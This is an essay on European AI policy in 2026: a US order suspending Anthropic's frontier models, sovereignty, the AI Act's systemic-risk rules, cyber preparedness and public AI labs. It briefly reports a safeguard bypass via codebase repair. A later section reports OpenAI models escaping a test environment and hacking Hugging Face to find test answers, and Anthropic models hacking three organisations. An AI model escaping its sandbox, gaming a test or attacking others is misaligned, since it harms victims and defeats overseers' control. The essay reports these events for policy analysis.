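A year later, the US government gave Europeans a different reason to worry about sovereignty. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most capable models, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released the models only days earlier. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company explained that it had to switch them off for all its customers to be sure of complying.

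The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same weaknesses. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted them to do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

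Britain and the EU sought exemptions. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reports that EU and American officials discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but that Washington made no commitment to it. More than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The first exceptions went to a small group of American cybersecurity firms.

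The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and work with it on protocols for current and future models. Sobhan (2026) adds in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. The EU had no part in these terms, although they affect what European customers can use. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the US government's request.

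Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note published three days after the order, argued that this threat was no longer hypothetical. It cited earlier examples, such as Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. The Council thought a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary office software and cloud services was unlikely, but that the US now treated the most advanced language models as strategic assets. It wanted Europe to buy more European technology, attract foreign engineers from American laboratories and build its own frontier models.

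The Council's note is awkward for safety advocates because it also criticises warnings about catastrophic risk. It attributes them to a strategy by large technology companies, which could use the alleged danger to keep the best models to themselves and shut out open competitors. Some companies might well benefit from such fears. In this case, though, the company that lost its product had argued the danger was small, and the government acted against its wishes. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it.

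Analysts closer to the safety field drew other lessons. The Centre for Future Generations' preparedness plan had already listed dependence on foreign suppliers and AI-enabled attacks as threats to Europe's autonomy. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which the Centre's staff co-wrote with RAND, had called for a European preparedness plan six months before the order.

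Afek Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, linked the episode to the AI Act. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026), he argued that governments would no longer ignore the release of very capable models. They could respond with scientific tests and clear thresholds, or with sudden political decisions. He wanted Europe to enforce the Act, develop its capacity to evaluate models and talk to developers before release. This is probably the best sovereignty argument for the systemic-risk rules. If European officials can't judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous, they have to accept the judgement of Washington or the model's developer.

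The episode is weaker evidence of American hostility to Europe. The order applied to foreigners everywhere, and in practice American customers lost access too. Shamir thought it plausible that the government wanted to cut off everyone's access to Fable and used export controls because they were available. The rules on frontier models would not have prevented the cut-off, since the AI Act does not require a provider to keep selling a model in Europe.

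### Sovereignty as a reason for lighter rules

Opponents of strict regulation also appeal to sovereignty. In March 2026, while lawmakers were negotiating the Digital Omnibus on AI, a group of industry associations wrote that Europe "must strengthen its digital sovereignty and competitiveness". In their *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, published by the European Round Table for Industry, they said this would be possible only if lawmakers removed unnecessary burdens on European companies. The associations wanted AI in machinery, medical devices and other regulated products to follow the existing laws for those products, so that manufacturers would not have to prove compliance twice.

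The statement put the cost of complying with regulation at around €500 billion a year across the EU economy. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, produced that figure by scaling up an estimate from 2014 to the size of today's economy. The figure covers regulation in general, so it can't be used to work out the cost of the AI Act. The statement did not ask for any change to the systemic-risk rules.

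The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026) made a broader case that October. The name The54 refers to a plan for 27 entrepreneurs and 27 scientists, though 59 people signed the letter. Euronews' *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'* (2026) names the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the economist Philippe Aghion and the heads of ElevenLabs and Lovable among the signatories. They warned that Europe would lose its technological sovereignty without immediate action, and called for "binding simplification" of the EU's digital rules. They welcomed the first Digital Omnibus but said it should be only a start. They also asked for much more public and private investment in AI, and complained that Europe could not be satisfied with regulating technology that others had invented.

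The two sides disagree about sovereignty because supporters of the Code stress Europe's ability to set its own rules, while the founders stress its ability to build its own technology. A country can have either without the other. Europe can regulate American models without having equally good ones of its own, and a European government could adopt rules under foreign pressure even if it had a strong domestic developer.

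The two positions are easier to combine than the rhetoric suggests. Lawmakers could remove duplicate duties on machinery and still require the largest developers to test their models for dangers. In their chapter on simplification, the founders accept that Europe must always protect human safety, and they don't mention the duties on model providers. But they give no criterion for deciding which rules to keep, and their demand to simplify the "entire digital rulebook" can easily extend to model providers' duties. Signatories also have different interests in sovereignty. Lovable, for example, builds its coding product on American frontier models, so it would suffer if a dispute between Brussels and Washington interrupted access to them.

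Defenders of the AI Act responded by again asking who would benefit from weakening it. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*, the Social Democrats in the German parliament warned during the omnibus negotiations that the proposed changes would be better for foreign companies than for European ones. Nemitz and Oueslati had made a similar argument about the Code. The argument is harder to apply to the omnibus, because many of the companies asking for those changes were European manufacturers.

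### Whether market access gives the EU leverage

The claim about market access is legally correct, since a provider that sells a model in the EU must follow the AI Act wherever it is based. Whether a provider would rather leave depends on what it earns in the EU and what the rules cost. For example, a developer with €4 billion in annual EU revenue and a 15% profit margin there would lose €600 million a year by leaving. Even if compliance cost €20 million a year, far more than The Future Society's estimate of around €1 million per model, the developer would make much more money by staying.

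The maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would also be €600 million in this example, but only a developer that broke the rules would risk it. A developer that left the EU market would also lose customers to competitors. The calculation becomes less favourable for the EU if a rule forces a developer to delay a release everywhere or change a model worldwide.

Europe would lose something too, and how much depends on how many models become unavailable. Shamir estimated that losing Fable and Mythos would do only modest economic damage in the short run, because most tasks don't need the most capable model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available. heise's *Europe can and must break free from AI dependencies* likewise considered the loss minor for the daily work of cybersecurity organisations. *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* estimated that the open model GLM 5.2 was five to six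 months behind the strongest models companies had released. The essay called it tempting but only partly true to conclude from this small gap that Europe could give up the best models with little harm. If all the American developers left, the damage would be much greater, especially for companies that build products on their models.

A delay is more likely than a complete withdrawal and has several precedents under other EU laws. Questions from the Irish privacy regulator delayed the EU launch of Google's Bard chatbot until July 2023, about four months after its first release. Meta postponed its AI assistant in 2024 for similar reasons and introduced it the following March. Apple kept several AI features from EU users for months and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. In his Paris speech, Vance said that some smaller firms blocked European users to avoid the GDPR.

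These cases show that companies will hold products back, but that the large ones usually enter the market. Italy is a particularly clear example of leverage. In March 2023 its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The service returned about four weeks later with more privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and age checks. OpenAI chose to meet most of the regulator's demands even though Italy is a much smaller market than the EU.

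No well-documented case has emerged of a provider withholding a frontier model because of the systemic-risk rules. Europe got access to Anthropic's Mythos about two months after a small group of American organisations, but Shamir attributed the delay to Europe's slowness in negotiating early access and did not blame the AI Act. Most large developers also signed the Code against the wishes of the US government, which is evidence that they value the European market. This evidence is not conclusive, because the final text was weaker than earlier drafts and the Commission had offered signatories more trust and less paperwork.

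The argument is much weaker against the US government than against companies. The US government can answer a European fine with tariffs on cars or machinery, so the cost of enforcing an AI rule may fall on industries unrelated to AI. It can also order an American developer to stop serving Europe, as it did in June 2026. Anthropic obeyed the same day, giving up all its revenue from the two models, and could not have refused however much business it had in Europe.

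Shamir hoped that Europe could make such orders less likely by becoming more important to American developers as a customer and as a location for data centres. He compared this with Nvidia, which he thought had received permission to sell chips in China because the Chinese market mattered so much to it. Companies with a lot to lose in Europe would have a reason to lobby against restrictions. But the French AI and Digital Council pointed out that hosting computers in France would not stop the US from switching off an American service, because the order would apply to the company wherever its computers were.

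Under the EU's most powerful sanction, the AI Office can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the market, but this would affect European users much as the American order did. Providers will take the threat of withdrawal seriously only if they believe that Europe could manage without the model. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said in June 2026 that Europe was "better off without these models" because of their cybersecurity risks. Few governments would go that far, but Shamir noted that European public administrations did not yet depend heavily on American AI models. The threat will become harder to carry out as that dependence grows.

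## The argument from cybersecurity, defence and preparedness

The arguments from trust, cost and sovereignty gave officials reasons to keep the systemic-risk rules, but those reasons had little to do with severe harm. The security argument is closer to what safety advocates originally feared. A model that helps someone shut down a power grid or make a biological weapon is both a frontier risk and a security threat, and governments already accept that they must prepare for such attacks. A model's developer can often detect a dangerous capability before anyone else, so advocates could present the duties to test models, secure them and report incidents as part of Europe's defences.

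Presenting frontier-risk rules as a matter of security and preparedness also moved them into a policy area with more money and a different attitude to cost. In March 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise around €800 billion for defence. Under the simplification programme, officials counted the hours that companies spend on compliance, but governments build flood barriers without expecting them to pay for themselves every year. The Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025), also published that March, argues that the long-term gains from preparing for crises exceed the costs, and counts competitiveness among those gains. Safety advocates could use the same reasoning to defend rules meant to prevent rare disasters.

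### A preparedness strategy that left out AI

The Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief wrote the strategy in response to Russia's war in Ukraine, sabotage, the COVID-19 pandemic and worsening floods and fires. Its 30 key actions include larger stockpiles, joint civilian and military exercises, and guidelines to help households manage on their own for 72 hours. The strategy takes an "all-hazards approach", which covers both natural disasters and human-made threats. The Commission also promised to check how new laws affect preparedness and to complete, in 2026, a joint assessment of the risks and threats facing the EU.

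Severe AI risks would fit this approach well, but advocates had to make the connection themselves. Neither the strategy nor any of the 63 actions in the European Commission's *Annex to the Joint Communication on the European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) mentions AI. The strategy comes closest when it lists "emerging disruptive technologies" as a topic for cooperation with NATO.

In December 2025 Negele and colleagues urged von der Leyen to commission an "AGI Preparedness Report" with the political authority of the Draghi report. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and thought it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They warned that it could transform warfare, help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction, or pursue goals that conflict with human values. Copying the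 Draghi report's format was sensible, since that report had shown how much one well-known author could change priorities in Brussels.

But they acknowledged that many relevant decisions on defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure belong to national governments. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The EU's Preparedness Union* makes the related criticism that the 2025 strategy may lose effectiveness by scaling up a national concept to the EU level. Advocates who rely on the preparedness argument therefore have to persuade 27 governments as well as the Commission, whereas the AI Office alone enforces the systemic-risk rules.

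### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) worked out the idea in more detail in *AI Preparedness*, its paper of twenty policy options from early 2026. It argued that a government that bets on one forecast of AI progress may be dangerously unprepared for another. It therefore looked for policies that would be useful in all of five scenarios:

- **Plateau:** Progress slows and freely downloadable models spread. Europe faces many small threats, such as phishing and targeted manipulation.
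- **Big AI:** A few companies control the best models and can use access to them as leverage.
- **Arms Race:** The United States and China compete for the lead and neglect safety, which makes AI-enabled attacks more likely.
- **Diplomacy:** A serious incident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, leads governments to negotiate limits. They then need secure facilities for checking that everyone complies.
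- **Takeoff:** AI systems automate their own improvement. Human oversight becomes difficult, and protecting the models and the computers that train them becomes urgent.

Seven CFG staff members scored more than forty ideas for urgency, political chances, difficulty and usefulness in each scenario. They rated six of the final twenty as very urgent:

| Measure | Political chances | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
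| Unify EU capital markets | Low | High |
| Hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay | Medium | High |
| Create zones with faster permits for data centres | Medium | Medium |
| Use AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks | High | Medium |
| Fund research to protect models against misuse | Medium | High |
| Fund basic research on AI safety | High | Low |

An official who cares only about competitiveness would probably want the capital markets and the data centres anyway. Putting safety research on the same list presents it as one more investment in European strength. CFG warned against "cherry-picking" and described the options as a system of interdependent parts, but a government could still build the data centres and leave out the safety research.

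The scoring method also has a weakness when used to choose precautions against rare disasters, because it favours measures that help somewhat in every scenario over measures that matter enormously in one. CFG acknowledged that the scores reflect its staff's judgement and are only indicative.

CFG's reasons for protecting models against misuse are unusual for a safety organisation. Anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. If researchers found safeguards that survived such tampering, Europe could keep using open models, which it can run and modify under its own laws. If researchers failed, CFG expected Europe to face a choice between dangerous models and restrictive rules that would increase its dependence on foreign suppliers. It therefore recommended the research partly because it "reduces pressure for restrictive governance", a reason that even someone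 who dislikes regulation can accept. However, CFG also admitted that preventing the misuse of open models may be technically impossible.

The systemic-risk rules are a small part of the plan. CFG wanted the AI Office to have enough resources to enforce them, but also suggested considering a higher compute threshold, which would release some models from the strictest duties. It argued that Europe has too little control over the leading developers to stop threats easily at their source, so technical resilience is its most viable defence. The AI Act is one of the few tools that let Europe act at the source, but a reader of the plan could reasonably conclude that funding cyber defence matters more than Article 55.

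### Security duties and the military exclusion

Much of Article 55 is security work in the ordinary sense, most clearly the cybersecurity duty. Adversarial testing resembles the exercises in which banks hire specialists to break into their systems. Incident reporting, like the reporting duties that EU cybersecurity law already places on hospitals and energy companies, lets authorities warn others about attacks.

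The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks only partly fits the security argument. Any security ministry would see cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as its responsibility, but most would leave large-scale discrimination to other bodies. Loss of control over an AI system falls in between, because the danger comes from the system itself, while security agencies mostly plan for hostile people and states.

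Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to national governments. Most frontier models still fall under the Act because their uses are not exclusively military. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public must comply with Article 55 even if an army also buys it, but the Act does not govern what the army then does with the model.

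Advocates can therefore argue that the rules protect Europe from the misuse of commercial models, but not that they make military AI safe. This gap could grow as defence spending on AI rises. If a European company trained a frontier model only for armed forces, Article 55 would probably not apply, even though spies could steal that model too.

### Cyber-capable models and the Action Plan

By 2026, attackers had already used AI in serious cyberattacks. CFG cited an espionage campaign that Anthropic had uncovered in September 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude model against major targets around the world and broke into several. In spring 2026, European officials were negotiating for access to models that were much better at finding weaknesses in software. Sharecast News (2026) reported on 11 May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model marketed for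 this purpose, while talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model were at an earlier stage.

IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined to discuss Mythos' risks with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if necessary. The Commission was now treating the AI Act as a security tool. But those powers are for evaluating a model and don't oblige a developer to let a European electricity company use it to find flaws in its own systems.

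The Commission addressed both needs on 7 July in the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The plan lists the AI Act with the EU's main cybersecurity laws, and states that together they contribute to the objectives of the Preparedness Union Strategy and of ProtectEU, the EU's internal security strategy. Fifteen months after publishing a preparedness strategy that ignored AI, the Commission had made the connection that advocates wanted. Its main measures are:

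- A European capacity for evaluating AI models, planned for 2027. It must cover cybersecurity and could also give early warning of other systemic risks, such as those from biotechnology.
- A "blueprint" for access, due by the end of 2026, with criteria for deciding which European organisations should get models with advanced cyber capabilities. It should also set out what to do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access.
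- A secure platform, due at the same time, on which operators of critical infrastructure can test AI tools without endangering real systems.
- Faster repair of software flaws, starting with open-source components that critical infrastructure relies on.
- A working group with the European Defence Agency on the risks of using frontier models in defence, which the AI Act mostly leaves to national governments.

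Building evaluation capacity is probably the most useful measure for safety advocates. The Commission noted that most leading external evaluators are based outside the EU, and called it urgent to bring some of this expertise to Europe. It also described external evaluation as an emerging best practice and promised criteria for evaluators under the Code of Practice. In June 2025 advocates had asked for mandatory third-party testing. The plan would supply more testers but not make their use mandatory, and the blueprint creates no new obligations for providers.

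It is hard to say how much the advocates contributed to this. When the Centre for Future Generations announced in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that a new foundation called Arq would take over this work, it said that official EU strategies had cited its research. It added that AGI preparedness had gone from a niche concern to a "mainstream priority" across the EU institutions. The Action Plan is consistent with that claim, but its evidence on threats comes largely from public bodies such as ENISA and the UK AI Security Institute. Officials who were struggling to get access to Mythos also had their own reasons to act.

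### The July breaches and the official response

Two weeks after the Commission published the plan, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were looking for the answers to the security test they were taking. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue first assumed that a leading AI lab was behind the attack because it was so sophisticated. On 31 July, Anthropic said its own models had hacked three other organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

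"We got lucky this time," said Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, about the Hugging Face breach. She called it a clear warning about two of the systemic risks the Commission has identified, presumably cyberattacks and loss of control. The breach involved both, since no person had ordered the attack. Many officials had considered loss of control speculative, but here it led to an ordinary crime with a victim. Still, the consequences OpenAI disclosed were far from catastrophic, and the incident doesn't show how likely a much worse one is.

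CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts") used the breach to argue for stricter oversight and compared AI with aviation. European rules require any failure that could bring down a large aircraft to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and a public agency checks the manufacturer's evidence, but AI developers mostly assess their own models against limits they set themselves. The comparison is a good argument for independent checks but less helpful for deciding how safe a model must be, because engineers have decades of data on aircraft failures and nobody can yet calculate so precisely the chance that an agent will escape.

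CeSIA combined the security argument with those about sovereignty and the small number of providers. On 9 July, before OpenAI's disclosure, CeSIA, six other European organisations, several leading researchers and Brando Benifei wrote to von der Leyen to ask for diligent enforcement. The breach made that request more urgent. Safety organisations cited the year's incidents again in their letter of November 2026.

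The official response was cautious. On 31 July the Commission announced 38 more staff for the AI Office and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and its enforcement powers took effect two days later. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* quotes a Commission official who promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers and a critic who described Europe's response as "silence". Uuk reports that Axel Voss complained that enforcement of the duties on loss of control was "not on the level" he would like. The Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents.

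The breach's legal status was also unclear, according to a New York Times article that Uuk summarises, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. However, Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market during the test, the exemption would be harder to apply to it than to the unreleased model. The breach is therefore strong evidence that testing itself can be dangerous, but weaker evidence that the existing rules would have prevented it.

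Stricter enforcement would also fail to stop some threats. CeSIA noted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a freely downloadable model that came close to the best American ones, without publishing any safety evaluation. The AI Office could order Moonshot to withdraw the model from the European market, but criminals could keep the copies they had already downloaded, so Europe needs better cyber defences whatever happens to Article 55.

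### Secrecy, neglected rights and faster development

Security policy tends to concentrate information among officials. Confidentiality rules will cover test results from the new platform, and industry contributors may receive only aggregated information. The high-security data centres that CFG proposed for intelligence and defence would be even harder for the public to scrutinise. In May, elected lawmakers could not get a meeting with Anthropic about Mythos while the Commission was negotiating privately with the company. If the systemic-risk rules become mainly a matter for security agencies, citizens may learn less about the models' dangers and how their own governments use them.

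Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed account of how a model helped with an attack could help the next attacker. Much of the secrecy already exists. The European Commission objected that developers and foreign governments often decide who gets the most capable models without disclosing their criteria, and a published European process would be more open. CFG wanted conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods for experts whom governments hire from AI companies. These answers would be more convincing if the Parliament or another independent body could inspect the results that the public can't see.

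A second worry is that policymakers will overlook harms to people's rights. An official who thinks only about hackers has little reason to defend the duty to assess discrimination, since losing a job offer because of a biased model is not an attack. Some defensive measures could even weaken existing protections. CFG counted data protection rules among the burdens that slow defenders, and suggested faster approval for defensive AI tools, though "without compromising accountability".

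The law itself has not narrowed in this way. McNeil reported that when the Commission announced the start of enforcement, its list of systemic risks still included harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's November 2026 statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers called safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for AI, and also wanted Europe to safeguard fundamental rights and democratic accountability. But the Commission's list doesn't set priorities among these risks, and the AI Office has a small staff. After a summer of hacking incidents, it will be tempted to spend most of its time on cyberattacks.

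Safety advocates should be most troubled by the objection that fear of powerful models can become a reason to build them faster. The Action Plan calls for European frontier models, including for defence, and puts the investment needed at hundreds of billions of euros, but warns that the cost of not building them may be even larger. Some people who warn about frontier risks are also impatient. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote CFG's plan and later moved to Arq, feared that the Commission's proposal to triple data-centre capacity was "too little, too late", according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*.

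One reply is that Europe is too far behind to speed up the race much. CFG thought Europe was unlikely to develop models that could compete with those of the richest American and Chinese developers. It noted that the EU's planned "gigafactories" would together hold about 500,000 advanced chips, while OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025. Researchers also need computing power to test models and study how to make them safe. But the argument that Europe is too far behind weakens as the investment succeeds, and CFG's own Arms Race scenario describes how competition leads states to neglect safety.

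The Commission's advisers suggested letting lower-risk applications progress quickly, while requiring stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards for uses that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse. Under that approach, a ministry could start using AI now to look for flaws in its own software, but wait much longer before letting an agent make changes to a live power grid.

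## Safety goals inside proposals for public AI investment

Besides finding new reasons for existing rules, some safety advocates proposed that Europe spend public money on developing advanced AI, with safety research as part of the project's purpose. This suited the competitiveness agenda better than a defence of Article 55 could, since Draghi had asked for more investment as well as simpler regulation. But it was awkward for the many advocates who think competition to build more powerful models is dangerous.

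The most detailed proposal was the Centre for Future Generations' "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that more than 20 governments fund together.

### The plan for a CERN for AI

CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, had called for a "CERN for AI" since 2018, before the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) took up the idea. In July 2024, von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does. Bálint Pataki and Max Reddel cited both her proposal and the new Draghi report in CFG's October 2024 op-ed, *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment*, and argued that trustworthy AI was an area where European developers could get ahead of their rivals.

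The safety argument was more prominent in the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, the 2024 report that introduced the plan. The report described making frontier AI safe and reliable as an unsolved scientific problem. It argued that the EU could not leave this problem to foreign companies, "nor can it bank on regulation alone".

A full blueprint, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, followed in January 2025. The institute would run four kinds of programme:

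- **Foundational:** research on what happens inside models, on mathematical guarantees about their behaviour, and on more reliable reasoning.
- **Scaling:** training large models with the methods that work.
- **Applied:** tools for uses such as cybersecurity and managing power grids.
- **Hardware:** more efficient chips, and tamper-resistant features that help verify how people use them.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) proposed reserving at least 25% of computing power and staff spending for its plan's foundational programmes, because it feared that money would otherwise shift towards work with quick results. If the floor applied to the whole budget of €30 to €35 billion, it would guarantee roughly €8 billion over three years. CFG's *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* estimates that the AI industry spends only about 2% of its research budget on safety.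 The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because CFG's foundational research includes reducing hallucinations, which companies already have a commercial reason to do. Even so, a guaranteed share would have been the plan's strongest protection for safety research.

Universities and companies across Europe would do much of the less sensitive work, under programme directors with a lot of freedom. Draghi had recommended this arrangement, which copies ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. In-house teams, usually working in secure facilities, would handle research that could also help attackers. At first, the institute would publish its models for anyone to download. If later models became too dangerous for that, it would license them to vetted companies, and it would run the most dangerous ones only on its own servers.

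National representatives would control the institute's strategy, with advice from two independent expert boards. CFG wanted Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, alongside countries in the EU and the European Economic Area. Other countries could join as partial members, without votes or access to sensitive work. The institute would also write the kind of safety and security framework that the draft Code of Practice required of model providers. A separate plan would set out in advance when growing capabilities should trigger stricter oversight. CFG left the exact thresholds to the institute's management and board.

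About €25 billion of the budget would pay for data centres. CFG considered the EU's existing "AI factories" too small because each was capped at €400 million, enough for only about 5,000 leading chips, while OpenAI and others were building clusters of more than 100,000. The total budget was about a third of the budget for Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme.

### What the Commission adopted

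In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, and described the partnership as "akin to a CERN for AI". The quotation is from EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 200m AI investment plan at Paris action summit*, whose headline should read 200 billion. In *EU launches InvestAI initiative* (2025), the European Commission also promised the AI Research Council. The Commission adopted CFG's case for computing power but not its research mission, because the gigafactories are meant to serve many scientists and companies with their own goals.

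Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported the next step in July. That November, Xinhua reported that von der Leyen had put the cost of the seven centres at about €30 billion. Europe may therefore spend roughly what CFG asked for, but the centres' users will largely decide how much of the computing power goes to safety research.

CFG next tried to influence RAISE, the institute that grew out of the promised research council. Its 2025 submission asked the Commission to make RAISE the research hub of a CERN for AI, with a physical headquarters and a large initial investment in trustworthiness. The Commission instead launched RAISE as a virtual institute that November. According to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*, it works as a distributed network and received €107 million from Horizon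 Europe. That is about 0.3% of the larger budget CFG had proposed. EOC's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* lists better cancer treatments and earthquake predictions among RAISE's goals, neither of which concerns the safety of frontier models.

The Frontier AI Initiative came closer to CFG's idea. The Commission announced it in October 2025 and launched it at a summit in Berlin the following month. The Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* gives the initiative's aim as improving the EU's "competitiveness, sovereignty and security" in trustworthy frontier AI. France, Germany and the Commission also planned a non-profit laboratory whose models would be more reliable as well as more capable.

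CFG endorsed the initiative and set five conditions for its success:

1. A precise mission centred on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs), robustness and human agency.
2. Effective sharing of computing power, data and money between the partners.
3. Security suited to research that foreign governments might want to steal.
4. Leaders with both technical credibility and political skill.
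5. Governance that does not require consensus for every decision.

Only the first and third conditions concern safety directly. The list did not repeat the demand for a 25% floor, so CFG was now asking for a safety mission without a guaranteed budget. That may have been realistic for an outside organisation commenting on a plan governments had already made, but it made the mission easier to weaken.

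### What Europe funded

The European Commission's first large competition under this agenda was the Frontier AI Grand Challenge of February 2026. The announcement, *Turning strategy into action* (2026), offered one winner a year's use of up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership. The winner had to train a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. The word "trustworthy" appears once in the announcement, in a closing sentence about the wider European AI ecosystem.

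In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) promises an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages and mentions no safety research. CFG's blueprint made open release depend on how dangerous a model was, whereas this competition made it part of the award.

The AI Act may impose more safety work on this project than the competition did. If training EUROPA's model takes 10^25 operations or more, the Act's systemic-risk rules will presumptively apply despite the open-source licence. By the usual formula, a model that uses all of its 400 billion parameters for each token reaches that threshold after about 4.2 trillion training tokens. The Commission encouraged designs that use only some of the parameters for each token, which need less computing power. A model of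 the same size that used a tenth of its parameters at a time would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

The Commission also asked over 100 experts for advice. Its *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) reports that the experts considered computing infrastructure and energy the most urgent priorities for the next two years. They also wanted easier access to capital, clearer rules on training data and a strategy for securing access to foreign models. The summary's key insights do not include safety research. This emphasis is unsurprising because the Commission had mainly invited developers, investors and industrial companies.

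The planned laboratory took longer than CFG had expected. In February 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the laboratory's early research priorities included reinforcement learning, AI agents, physical AI and world models, which learn how an environment behaves. The laboratory's funding, location and leadership were still undecided, although CFG had understood that the initiative would launch by the end of March.

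On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as a way to combine public computing power with private investment in a research laboratory. This is probably the laboratory Bertuzzi described, since the plans are so similar. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) puts private commitments at €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports total initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

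Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, runs a parallel scheme. It gives up to ten teams a share of €125 million to build frontier laboratories that can compete with American and Chinese leaders, according to the OECD.

| Project | Resources | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI (CFG's proposal) | €30–35 billion over three years | Trustworthy general-purpose AI |
| RAISE pilot | €107 million | AI in science |
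| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC capacity for a year | An open European model |
| SPRIND's competition | €125 million over two years | New frontier laboratories |
| EFAI | More than €1 billion at the start | A non-profit research laboratory |

The safety aims survived mainly in the wording. The Commission still calls its goal trustworthy frontier AI, and EFAI has the non-profit, public-private form that CFG wanted. But neither RAISE nor the Grand Challenge was designed around making powerful models safe, and EFAI's seven founding countries don't include Britain, Switzerland or Canada. EFAI has not yet started work, so it could still give safety research a large role.

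### Whether Europe should build frontier models

CFG argued that European leaders would struggle to shape AI from outside the industry, and that a public institute could set an example that other developers would have to match. A non-profit would also be under less pressure to release models before they were ready. CFG wanted an institute that could one day "responsibly push the envelope" with the world's most advanced systems.

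CeSIA's Charbel-Raphaël Segerie has also supported building frontier models, although his organisation has been among the most insistent on their dangers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Robinson, Segerie and colleagues, 2025) argued that a partnership of "bridge powers", countries between the two AI superpowers, could feasibly produce such models and was essential to these countries' sovereignty, security and economic growth. According to the Paris Peace Forum's summary of the blueprint (2025), the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. The partners would therefore have to pool their resources, and they would start far behind.

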